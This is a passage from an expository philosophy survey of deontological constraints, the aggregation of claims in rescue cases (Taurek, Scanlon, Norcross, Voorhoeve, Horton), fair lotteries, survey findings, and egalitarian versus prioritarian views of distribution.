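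### One killing to prevent five

Even people who find the sheriff's case persuasive may be troubled by another. Five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person. A man, whom Chappell's draft *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) calls Protagonist, can stop all five murders, but only by killing a sixth innocent person. Rights seem to be all that is at stake on either side, with five killings if he refrains and one if he acts. Nearly all deontologists say that he must refrain. Hurley's *Paradox of Deontology* (2013) gives the ordinary reasoning: the would-be murderers have a duty not to kill their victims, and Protagonist has the same duty to his, which preventing their crimes does not cancel.

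Scheffler's (1985) *Agent-centred restrictions, rationality, and the virtues* discusses constraints that a person may not violate even to minimise violations of the same constraint. Scheffler made the difficulty with such constraints famous. If killing is so bad that nobody may do it, it is hard to see why a person may not commit one murder to prevent five others. A defender might object to killing because it destroys something of great value, treats the victim as a mere thing, or violates a right. Each of these reasons also applies to the other five murders, so each seems to count five times over in favour of preventing them. Scheffler considers defending the constraint by showing either that it serves some higher maximising purpose or that there is more to being rational than maximising.

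One drastic reply is to deny that wrongs add up. On this view, every wrong is done to someone, and no one suffers the sum of five murders, so five murders are not worse than one. The 2024 revision of *Deontological Ethics* credits Tenenbaum with a recent objection. If nobody suffers the sum of five wrongs, then nobody suffers the sum of five harms either, so the bystander has no reason to turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. Few deontologists want to accept that conclusion, so most look for another reply.

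### Whose killing it is

Many deontologists reply that the duty not to kill is personal. A father has a duty to feed his own children, and he doesn't fulfil it by letting them go hungry while he persuades two other fathers to feed theirs. Likewise, each of us has a duty not to kill, which differs from a duty to minimise killings. Philosophers call such duties agent-relative. If constraints are agent-relative, Protagonist's position is not contradictory, because he never had the goal of minimising killings.

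Critics find this answer self-absorbed, since Protagonist keeps his own record clean while five people die. It also has trouble with a case in which he himself has poisoned the five, now regrets it, and can save them only by killing a sixth person for an organ that contains the antidote. If the number of killings on his own record were what mattered, he should kill the sixth person, because he would then have killed one person instead of five, but most deontologists think he should not.

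Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, addresses part of this problem by basing the constraint on the relation between an agent and the people she would victimise. On such a view, Protagonist refrains because of what he owes the person he would harm, not because of his own moral record, so the constraint looks much less self-absorbed. But he has also poisoned the other five and so is already related to them as their killer, and it isn't obvious why what he owes the sixth person should come before what he owes them.

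Chappell has raised a newer objection, which starts from what other people should want. Suppose a bystander who believes in constraints sees Protagonist deciding whether to kill the sixth person. Should she hope that he does? *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a post about Chappell's paper in the first issue of the journal *Free & Equal*, calls the two possible answers "quiet" and "robust" deontology. A quiet deontologist thinks that the constraint applies only to Protagonist, so she hopes, as utilitarians do, that he will kill. A robust deontologist thinks that everyone should want him to respect the constraint.

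On the quiet view, a deontologist would refuse to kill the sixth person but would hope that other people were less scrupulous. If moral bioenhancement could strengthen everybody else's reluctance to harm, she would have the same reason as a utilitarian to hope this didn't happen. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, which draws on work by Tom Dougherty, rejects the quiet view and its claim that the agent and bystanders should prefer different things. It does seem strange to think that Protagonist would be doing a terrible wrong and yet be disappointed when he doesn't do it.

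The robust view faces a problem that Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, calls a new paradox. The problem appears when we also consider the possibility that Protagonist kills the sixth person but the plan fails.

| Outcome | Protagonist's victims | Other murderers' victims | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refrains | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| He kills, and the plan works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| He kills, and the plan fails | 1 | 5 | 6 |

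A robust deontologist prefers that Protagonist let five murders happen rather than kill one person to prevent them. If she cares about the five potential victims, she also strongly prefers that he kill one and save the five rather than kill one and fail, because five lives separate those outcomes. So she must prefer his not killing to his killing and failing by a margin of more than five lives. Yet those two outcomes differ by only one killing. She therefore has to either think that Protagonist's killing is worse than the other five put together, although he would be trying to save people and the others are ordinary murderers, or care much less about whether the rescue works. Chappell finds neither believable and thinks we should give up constraints.

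A robust deontologist can reply that the strengths of her preferences need not add up on a single scale. She can want Protagonist not to kill, and also want the plan to work if he does. People do hold attitudes like this. Someone may wish that a friend had never taken out a reckless loan but, now that he has, hope very much that the investment pays off. However, she can then no longer say how much better it is for Protagonist to refrain, and people who want their preferences to fit into one ranking will think she has only refused to combine them.

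### Inviolability and saveability

Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel argue that constraints are justified by the status they give everyone, including the people who die. If morality allowed anyone to kill an innocent person to prevent five murders, none of us would be inviolable, because whether somebody could permissibly kill us would depend on what other people were planning. If morality forbids it, everyone is inviolable, even the five people the murderers kill, since ignoring their status does not remove it. Protagonist could reduce the number of killings by killing the sixth person, but he could not make anybody more inviolable, because inviolability depends on what morality permits, not on what people do. So it would be a mistake to treat the constraint as a means of preventing violations.

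Shelly Kagan, a critic of constraints, answered that a morality without them gives people a different kind of high status. If others may kill one person to save five, then each person is so important that others may go to extraordinary lengths to save her, which Kagan called being saveable. People are inviolable under a morality with constraints but more saveable under one without them, so a defender of constraints has to show that being inviolable matters more. Nagel himself admitted that it is curious to argue that people have rights because it would be better if they had them.

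Kagan also attacked the distinction between doing and allowing harm, on which most constraints depend. In *The Limits of Morality* he argued that nobody has given a good reason why doing harm should be so much harder to justify than allowing it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* makes a similar objection. If constraints exist out of respect for victims, the difference between killing and letting die should matter to the victims in the right way, and it seems not to. The five people Protagonist fails to save lose exactly what the sixth would lose if killed. A defender of constraints can reply that being murdered is a distinct wrong, which people resent in a way they don't resent bad luck. That is true, but the five are murdered too. The sixth person differs only in that Protagonist would be the one wronging her, so the argument returns to whether that relation is enough to justify a constraint.

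*The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* retells a case from the philosopher Kowalczyk that makes inviolability look less attractive. Three people are inside suitcases, one on top of a track and two at the bottom, and nobody knows who is where. The two at the bottom will die unless someone pushes the one on top off the track, which kills that person instead. Pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three would want it. A deontologist who forbids pushing protects their inviolability against their own wishes and interests. One who allows it, because it is in everyone's interest so far as anyone can tell, has to explain why it would become wrong if somebody opened the suitcases and read out the names. Defenders of inviolability might allow the push because all three would consent to it. That answer is reasonable for the people in suitcases,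 but it doesn't extend to the sheriff's scapegoat, who knows that he is the one who would be harmed.

### When enough lives are at stake

Few people think that a constraint holds whatever the consequences. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question whether rights may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many deontologists think rights may give way in such cases. On this view, usually called threshold or moderate deontology, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, and perhaps to save five hundred, but not to save a million. A threshold deontologist who refuses to frame the scapegoat need not also refuse when the alternative is a war that kills everyone in the country.

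Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives. Then the sheriff may not frame the man to save 999 people, but he may to save 1,000, so the 999 would have reason to hope that somebody else gets into danger. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are arbitrary and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. It is not very damaging that no one can name the exact number, since we can't say exactly how few hairs make a man bald either, and some men are bald. The more serious objection is that nothing in the reasons for the constraint explains why it should ever give way. If the sheriff may not frame the man because a person is not a tool, that reason still applies when a million lives are at stake.

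Cook, in a thesis defending moderate deontology, proposes to find the thresholds by consulting people's common-sense intuitions, as if by a democratic vote. That would produce a number without anybody having to invent one, but it would not explain why the number matters, and people's intuitions about large numbers are poor. A better answer to Alexander may be that people's inviolability and their lives both matter, and that neither is worth an unlimited amount of the other. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but it also turns the constraint into a weighty consideration, which is close to Mill's view of it. It also requires the kind of balancing that Smart said he could not do.

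Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, finds a different problem, which arises even when the numbers are small. Suppose a constraint forbids harming one person to give another a somewhat greater benefit. Two prisoners are in pain, and a guard who wants to help them has two dials. Turning the left dial raises the first prisoner's pain by 1 unit and lowers the second's by 2. Turning the right dial does the reverse. Each turn breaks the constraint, but turning both leaves each prisoner with 1 unit less pain, which is surely permissible. The constraint therefore implies that two wrong acts can together make a permissible one. Huemer thinks consequentialism provides the most natural solution. A deontologist might reply that the constraint applies to the guard's whole plan, which harms nobody. That seems right if he intends from the start to turn both dials, but the deontologist then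 has to say how large a plan can be if harms along the way are to be ignored.

### Constraints as a ranking of outcomes

Some consequentialists have tried to end the dispute by including constraints in their own theory. James Dreier argued that one can restate practically any moral view as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, provided that each person may have her own ranking of outcomes. Protagonist ranks "five others murder" above "I murder one", so by refraining he brings about the best outcome on his own ranking. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* develops the idea and applies it to promises. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise in order to stop two other people from breaking theirs might aim to break as few promises as possible herself, and give that aim priority over reducing broken promises in general. Nozick had noted in 1974 that one could give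 one's own violations an infinite negative weight, but he called this a gimmicky way to turn a constraint into a goal.

The restatement is useful because it answers Scheffler's worry that constraints are irrational. A person who acts on constraints can be as consistent as any maximiser. But accepting the restatement means accepting nearly everything that deontologists wanted. Consequentialists have generally held that a good outcome is good from everybody's point of view, and a ranking that treats one's own killings as worse than other people's gives that up. The ranking must also depend on the time of the act as well as the person acting. To forbid Protagonist from killing the sixth person to save the five he has poisoned, it must rank his killing one person now as worse than his killing five over time. The restatement doesn't help the utilitarian either, because the sheriff still lets hundreds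 of people die whom he could have saved, and total welfare is lower, whether we describe him as obeying a constraint or as maximising his own ranking.

None of these replies settles whether constraints are sound. The agent-relative reply shows that constraints are coherent, but coherent principles may still be false, and Chappell's argument makes it hard to hold that everyone should want them respected. Inviolability best explains why anyone would want constraints, though Kagan's argument about saveable people shows that it is not the only way to honour a person. Still, many people are surer that the sheriff must not kill the man than they are of any premise on either side, and Smart also found that judgement hard to give up.

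If the judgement is right, Kudlek's prediction is not an objection, even if it is true. Suppose that a drug strengthens the sheriff's sense of justice and he refuses to frame the man, as Kudlek expects. Hundreds of people die, which is a terrible loss, but he was right to refuse, because framing the man would have been wrong. This defence covers only refusals that a sound constraint requires, so it would not excuse a sheriff whose new scruples stopped him from detaining the ringleaders.

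Persson and Savulescu can't use this defence, because they don't think harming is harder to justify than failing to benefit. On their view, as on Smart's, a treatment that made people more reluctant to harm would lead to more wrong refusals of this kind.

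## Whether the claims of many add up against the claim of one

Framing the scapegoat harms him, so a constraint can explain why it is wrong. Many choices between people involve no such harm. A rescuer with one boat and two groups of drowning people doesn't attack or use anyone, and only has to decide whom to help. A direct utilitarian would add up the benefits on each side and choose the larger total. Most people would also save five lives rather than one, but they wouldn't spare a million people mild annoyance rather than spare one man agony. Philosophers disagree about whether justice allows a rescuer to add up different people's claims to help, and about which claims to include.

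### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argues that we should not add up people's claims when deciding whom to save. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of surviving, and would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

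Suppose the drug belonged to David. Taurek thinks David could use it to save himself without wronging the other five, who would be murderers if they killed him for it. Someone else who owned the drug and was fond of David could then also use it to save him. But fondness is a weak reason, so it would not excuse an army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers and gave it to a friend. Taurek concludes that if fondness is enough to free the owner from saving the five, the owner never had a duty to save them, and an owner who is fond of nobody has no such duty either.

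Most people would answer that five deaths are worse than one, but Taurek asks, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose his life, and so would David. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and Taurek could save either five of them or the other one, he would save the five, because he cares about what the objects are worth to him. He cares about people because of what their losses mean to them, and no one suffers the five losses combined.

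Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects the inference from what David may do to what everyone else may do. Most people think that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but only because it is his arm. A bystander who could save either without losing anything ought to save the life. Taurek denies this, and Parfit points out that Taurek must then also deny that a bystander ought to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Parfit could think of nobody else who held such a view.

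Parfit also thinks Taurek exaggerates how hard it is to add up suffering. Fifty headaches in one person's life can together be worse than a single migraine, although they never produce the experience of a migraine. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty. Someone who agrees with Rawls that people are separate can accept this and still doubt that the total should decide what we do. But Taurek seems to need the much stronger claim that harm to one person is as bad as the same harm to each of a million.

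Taurek makes one concession to the view that numbers count. A volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south, and the coastguard has only one ship. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. Before they knew where they would be in an emergency, they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group, since it gave each of them the best chance of rescue. This justification would not persuade people who had always lived in the south.

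*Save the Five* turns the concession into an argument against Taurek. Six strangers are stranded, one on a small island and five on a larger one. A die has decided which of them is alone, and the rescuer does not know the result. If she could decide separately for each person, she should give each one a five-in-six chance of rescue rather than one in six, since doing so takes nothing from anyone else. Those six decisions together amount to sending the boat to the larger island, and she can make them without adding one person's loss to another's.

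A defender of Taurek can say that the rescuer should switch to tossing a coin once she knows who is on the small island. But learning only that it is the person whose surname comes second in the alphabet would be an odd reason to switch. *Save the Five* allows that knowing the people well might make a difference, but rescuers seldom know six people well without caring more about some than others, so Taurek's coin toss would rarely apply.

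### The technician and the viewers

Adding up claims is much less attractive when the losses are unequal. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. The station cannot free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting will not make his injury worse.

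Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. A utilitarian would need to know how many. If an hour of pain lowers Jones's well-being by 100,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by one, the viewers' total loss exceeds his when more than 100,000 people are watching.

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and that each person can object to a principle only on behalf of a single individual. The station should therefore compare Jones's claim with each viewer's claim separately, not with the audience's combined claims. Jones's claim is stronger each time, because he has far more at stake than any single viewer.

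Comparing claims in pairs does not help a rescuer who must choose between one life and five, because every comparison is a tie. Scanlon answers that if the rescuer then treats either choice as acceptable, the four additional people can complain that she has decided as though they were not there. Frances Kamm also concludes that the rescuer should save the five. She balances the one person's claim against the equal claim of someone in the larger group, which leaves the other four claims in favour of saving the five. Michael Otsuka objects that those four claims settle the matter only in combination with the claim already balanced, so her method still adds claims together.

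Another problem is that comparing claims in pairs would always put saving one person's life before saving any number of people's legs, sight or hearing, and few people would run a hospital that way.

### A death for enough headaches

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends adding up all the way. In *Great Harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) imagines a billion people who face a day of moderate headache, with no accidents, lost work or harsh words as a result. Most people think that one death is worse than any number of such headaches. Norcross argues that their other beliefs contradict this:

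1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for a day.
3. If one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have the headache.

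Premise 1 seems safe to accept because the risks would kill five people on average. Premise 2 fits how people behave, since many would drive to a chemist for painkillers without worrying about the risk on the road.

The argument in *Save the Five* also points towards Norcross's conclusion. Suppose one of five million and one people will die, nobody knows which, and the only way to prevent it is to give all the others a headache. Each person has about a one in five million chance of dying, and most would probably prefer that risk to a near-certain headache. Anyone who answers Taurek by appealing to improved chances therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify letting someone die to spare the others a headache. They could say that a person we know will die has a stronger claim than someone who merely might, but Taurek's defenders could make a similar reply.

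Critics of Norcross can reject premise 1. Otsuka holds that many people's small risks of death should not add up against the certainty of serious harm to one person. A difficulty with this view is that a policy that spared the one person would on average kill five others. Other critics reject premise 3, or accept the conclusion about which outcome is better but deny that we ought always to bring about the better outcome.

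Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, tries to make the conclusion less shocking by comparing it with speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, yet few people think a government does wrong by allowing faster driving for convenience. Carlson, in *Aggregating harms*, doubts the analogy. One difference is that drivers share both the convenience and the danger, whereas the person who dies to prevent headaches gets nothing in return.

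### Claims that are close enough

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep what is plausible both in adding up people's claims and in refusing to. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) starts from the common beliefs that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but that we ought to save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

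Under Voorhoeve's rule, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The rescuer should then satisfy the group of claims that count with the greatest total strength. The viewers' claims are too weak to count against Jones's, so no number of viewers could justify delaying his rescue.

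Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, offers a test for when a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one. It counts if the person who has it would be allowed to save himself rather than a stranger with the stronger claim. Most people would allow him to save himself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but not to save himself from a headache, so paraplegia counts against a death and a headache doesn't. The test gives a principled reason for drawing a line, but people who disagree about how selfish a person may be will draw it in different places.

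Kamm sets a stricter limit on when smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one. She accepts that a person may save himself from paraplegia rather than a stranger from death, but denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, calls it absurd to expect a public health service to act on this view.

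Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophers' mailing list. It asked whether preventing some number of cases of paraplegia, or of day-long mild headaches, should take priority over saving a young adult's life. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, which fits limited aggregation. Another 31% said no to both, and 4% said yes to both, as a utilitarian would. The sample is far from representative, but the public reacted similarly to a real policy. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for the state's health programme for poor people, and caused an outcry by placing tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis.

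### Preferences that run in a circle

The trouble with limited aggregation begins when harms of three sizes compete. Suppose that a lost leg is serious enough to count against a death, and a lost finger is serious enough to count against a lost leg, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. Suppose also that ten lost legs outweigh one death and ten lost fingers outweigh one lost leg. A rescuer who faces the options two at a time should then:

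- save ten people's legs rather than one person's life;
- save a hundred people's fingers rather than ten people's legs;
- save one person's life rather than a hundred people's fingers.

Each choice looks reasonable, but together they leave no best option. If the rescuer could save any one of the groups and kept switching to one that beat her current choice, she would never settle on a group.

Under Voorhoeve's rule, when all three options are open, the dying person has the strongest claim, so the fingers don't count and the rescuer should save the legs. If nobody can reach the dying person, the fingers count again and she should save those instead. So whether she should save a hundred people's fingers depends on whether she could also save the dying person, even though she wouldn't choose to do so.

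Voorhoeve answers with an example about promises. Someone may keep his spare room to himself rather than take in an asylum seeker, because taking her in would be generous but not required. Then an old friend, whom he once promised a bed, asks to stay. Because of this request, he may no longer keep the room empty, but he may still give it to the asylum seeker and explain this to the friend. In the same way, Voorhoeve thinks, letting someone die to save other people's fingers would be disrespectful, but letting them die to save legs would not.

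Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds replies of this kind convincing, and notes that even a utilitarian's choices can form a cycle if, for instance, one candidate for a prize would be miserable only if a particular rival won. Tomlin's own objections, which concern groups whose members face different harms, are harder to answer.

Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people from each losing a finger, rather than ten people from each losing a leg. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the hundred. If a claim counts only when it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim in the whole situation, the hundred fingers no longer count. The ten legs outweigh the one death, so the crew should turn the boat round, and the dying person's presence has made his own group less worth saving.

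To avoid this, the rule could measure each claim only against the strongest claim on the other side. The fingers would then be measured against legs and would still count. But suppose that saving ten people from losing a leg only just outweighs saving one person from death, and that one person about to lose a finger joins the dying person while a billion such people join the ten. The lone finger counts because the strongest claim against it is a leg, but the billion fingers don't count because the strongest claim against them is a life. So the lone finger could decide the case for the dying person's side, even though a billion people with the same claim are on the other side. Tomlin tries other versions of the rule and fears that every one will either treat equal claims unequally or let an added claim weaken its own side.

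Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) takes the attack further, and Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) explains it with hospital wards. In a simplified version, a hospital saves ten legs rather than one life, and separately saves ten thousand fingers rather than preventing a hundred cases of paralysis. Suppose the hospital now moves the dying patient in with the hundred facing paralysis, and the ten who could lose a leg in with the ten thousand who could lose a finger, and can treat only one of the merged wards.

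The hospital would have saved the dying patient if he had been alone in one ward and only the ten thousand fingers had been at stake in the other. If it still prefers the legs and fingers, it no longer saves him, even though his ward has gained a hundred people facing paralysis and the other ward only ten people about to lose a leg. If it instead saves the dying patient and the hundred, two groups that lost separately are saved together. Horton concludes that limited aggregation fails either way.

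Hart accepts that no limited view can avoid the reversal, but denies that this is a decisive objection. A football team of the best individuals can lose to eleven worse players who play well together, so the winners of separate contests need not win as a group. Hart would compare claims with the closest competing claims. In the merged wards, the paralysis cancels out the lost legs, which leaves only the fingers, and they don't count against the death. This explains the reversal, but whether the dying patient is saved still depends on how the hospital arranges its wards.

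Recent work has not settled the dispute. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that Horton's problem arises from a conflict between limited aggregation and principles about sequences of choices, and gives reasons to doubt those principles. Liao and Lim (2024) propose drawing the line at a threshold, while Kowalczyk (2024) presents a new puzzle for limited aggregation. Every side has to give up something that seems obvious. Norcross must accept letting a person die to prevent enough headaches, and Voorhoeve must accept that harmless-looking changes to a list of options can change which choice is right.

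### Fair chances

Taurek's coin may still appeal to someone who thinks numbers matter, because it gives David a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised this point against theories that judge a policy by its expected total well-being. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug for two patients who need it equally. Giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin would each save one life, so a utilitarian who looks only at lives saved is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

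In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which is a duty owed to that person, from other reasons for giving it to them. He argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a drug, giving it to one is unfair to the other, while destroying it would be perfectly fair but wasteful. A lottery gives each patient an equal chance of getting the dose, which partly substitutes for satisfying their claim. When claims are unequal, a weighted lottery can give the person with the stronger claim a better chance. Broome adds that a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh fairness.

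In Jens Timmermann's lottery for choosing whether to rescue one person or five, each of the six gets a ticket. If one of the five wins, the rescuer saves that person and the other four.

| Rescuer's method | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.33 |
| Taurek's coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

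With five people against one, tossing a coin saves two fewer lives on average than saving the five, and a lottery weighted by group size saves about two-thirds of a life fewer. With fifty against one, the coin saves 24.5 fewer lives on average, while the lottery still saves just under one fewer. Someone who feels strongly that everybody deserves a chance could therefore hold the lottery with only a small expected loss of life, though the loss would not seem small to the fifty if the one person won.

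Fairness may matter most when it sacrifices little welfare. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* rejects Taurek's view but suggests that a rescuer might toss a coin to decide whether to save a group of 1,000,000 or a group of 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance may be worth more than saving one more life.

### What lay people choose

Members of the public seem to think much the same. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), 109 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, completed a survey. Most were American, and their average age was 40. (Julian Savulescu is also one of the two advocates of strengthening the sense of justice.) Respondents imagined a newborn intensive care unit with one free bed and two critically ill infants, and could admit either infant or toss a coin. At the end they chose whether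 to send a lifeboat to five drowning people or to one.

Of the 90 who answered the lifeboat question, 88 (98%) would send the boat to the five, two would toss a coin and nobody chose the one. In every case but one, most respondents also favoured the infant with the better prospects. When one infant had a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 93% chose the first and 4% would toss a coin. When the chances differed by 10 points, about three-quarters chose the infant more likely to live, and when they were 51% and 49%, only 53% did. The exception was a choice between an infant expected to live for 41 years and one expected to live for 40, where two-thirds would toss a coin.

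The sample was small, and earlier surveys of the public found more support for equal treatment. In Norway and the United States, for example, people dividing a health budget between two illnesses gave priority to the more severe one, even when treating it did less good. Arora and colleagues also did not ask for reasons. Respondents may have thought it fair to save the five, or thought tossing the coin fairer but saved the five anyway because more people would live.

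The effect of a drug that strengthens their sense of justice would depend on their reasons. People who think it fair to save the five would only become surer of it, since justice and welfare would favour the same act. The weighing model from earlier gives a different result for people who think tossing a coin is fairer. Count each life as one unit of welfare, so that saving the five is worth two units more than tossing a coin, and suppose that a respondent rates the coin 1.5 units more just. With weights of 0.5 on both, the respondent saves the five, by 1 to 0.75. Doubling the weight on justice makes it 1 to 1.5, and the respondent tosses the coin, which saves two fewer lives on average.

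The respondents' near unanimity about the lifeboat suggests that few of them would switch so easily. The most likely to switch are those who already waver, and they waver mostly when tossing a coin would lose few extra lives. With survival chances of 51% and 49%, a doctor who tossed a coin would lose one more infant in every hundred such choices than if she always chose the infant with the better chance. With chances of 60% and 20%, she would lose twenty more, but hardly anyone favoured a coin toss in that case.

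Kudlek's worry has more force where many tiny benefits compete with one grave harm, as in Jones's case. About 95% of the people in Voorhoeve's survey already thought that no number of headaches could outweigh a life, so strengthening their conviction would not change their answer. But it might make them stricter about which smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one. Someone who now thinks that enough lost fingers outweigh a lost leg might come to see this as unfair to the person who loses the leg, and a health service run on that view would leave a great many treatable people untreated.

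## Equal shares against the larger total

In the rescue cases, people differed mainly in how much they stood to lose. People also differ in how well off they are to begin with, and many of us think justice should take account of this too. Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. He could move to a city, where the handicapped child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. He stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city, but he still thought it more urgent to help the handicapped child.

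Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) assigns numbers to a choice like this. In the suburb, the healthy child's welfare is 25 and the other child's is 9, while in the city they are 20 and 10. A utilitarian would choose the suburb, because its total is 34 and the city's is 30. Anyone who chooses the city accepts a smaller total for the sake of a better distribution, and philosophers disagree about what makes a distribution better.

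### Equality, priority and the worst off

Parfit calls people who think inequality is bad in itself telic egalitarians. They may also object to its effects, such as envy or the power some people gain over others, but they would think it bad that some people are worse off than others even if the two groups never learned of each other. Hardly anybody cares only about equality, because then it wouldn't matter to them whether everyone was equally happy or equally miserable. Most egalitarians also care about total welfare, and they have to judge case by case how much of it to give up for equality.

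Parfit contrasts this with the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Someone who holds this view doesn't care how people compare with one another. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at a low level of well-being would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

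Philosophers can write the priority view as a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a prioritarian transforms each person's well-being with a function that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the results. If the function is the square root, for example, raising one person's well-being from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising another's from 4 to 9. Functions that flatten faster give more priority to the badly off.

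In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a position between these two. Buchak holds that a person's good weighs more because that person is worse off than others, that a low absolute level doesn't give it extra weight, and that inequality is not bad in itself.

Rawls goes further than most egalitarians or prioritarians. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He meant it for the basic structure of a society, subject to equal liberties and equality of opportunity, not for parents choosing where to live. But its general form, which judges an outcome by the position of the worst off, is a useful extreme to compare with utilitarianism.

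Suppose that two people could both be at 50, or that one could be at 20 and the other at 100.

| Way of scoring the outcome | 50 and 50 | 20 and 100 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian total | 100 | 120 | 20 and 100 |
| Total minus 0.3 times the gap | 100 | 96 | 50 and 50 |
| Sum of square roots | 14.14 | 14.47 | 20 and 100 |
| Sum of cube roots | 7.37 | 7.36 | 50 and 50 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 7.82 | 7.60 | 50 and 50 |
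| Level of the worst off | 50 | 20 | 50 and 50 |

A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being agrees with the utilitarian here, so caring more about the badly off doesn't always mean giving up welfare. But a small change, from square roots to cube roots, would lead the prioritarian to choose the equal outcome and give up 20 units of well-being. An egalitarian would also choose the equal outcome if they counted each unit of the gap as more than a quarter of a unit of well-being.

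Even a prioritarian who scores each person by the logarithm of their well-being would let one of the two people fall almost to nothing if the other gained enough. A stronger version scores each person as minus one divided by their well-being. If both people start at 50, neither can fall below 25 under this version, however much the other gains. Under Rawls's rule, neither could fall below 50.

It can be hard to tell from someone's choices which of these views they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking is the same as one that subtracts some measure of inequality from the total. A person who keeps choosing 50 and 50 may therefore dislike the gap or be concerned about whoever would be at 20. An experimenter who sees only the choices can't easily tell which concern a drug has strengthened.

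### Levelling down

The best-known objection to valuing equality in itself is that someone could achieve it by harming the better off and helping nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, getting rid of it must be an improvement in at least one way. On this view, it would be in one way better if all sighted people lost their sight, even though no blind person would benefit. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection and says many people find the implication absurd.

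Some egalitarians accept the implication. Larry Temkin thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality isn't all that matters. Egalitarians who agree with him can still prefer equality to a much larger total. Suppose everyone has a welfare level of 100. If half the people rose to 200 and nobody lost, these egalitarians would welcome the change, because the gain would outweigh the inequality. But they could object if half rose to 200 and the other half fell to 70, even though the winners would gain more than three times what the losers lost.

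Parfit (2012) doesn't think this fully answers the objection. A theory can give the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. If nothing is good about blinding the sighted, it doesn't help to say that the good in it is always outweighed.

Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling-down objection, which gets some of its appeal from the assumption that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. He asks whether it would be bad if the most evil mass murderers fared better than the most benign saints, even though this might not be bad for any of them. If it would, inequality could also be bad without being bad for anyone. Parfit agrees that the assumption is weaker than it looks, and concludes that the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

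Prioritarians avoid the objection, because they see nothing good in a loss to the better off that helps nobody. So do the people Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, who think inequality is unjust only when someone is responsible for it. Parfit imagines a gust of wind scattering some resources unequally just as people are about to share them out equally. Someone who believes only that when people distribute things, they should do so equally has no reason to gather the resources up and start again.

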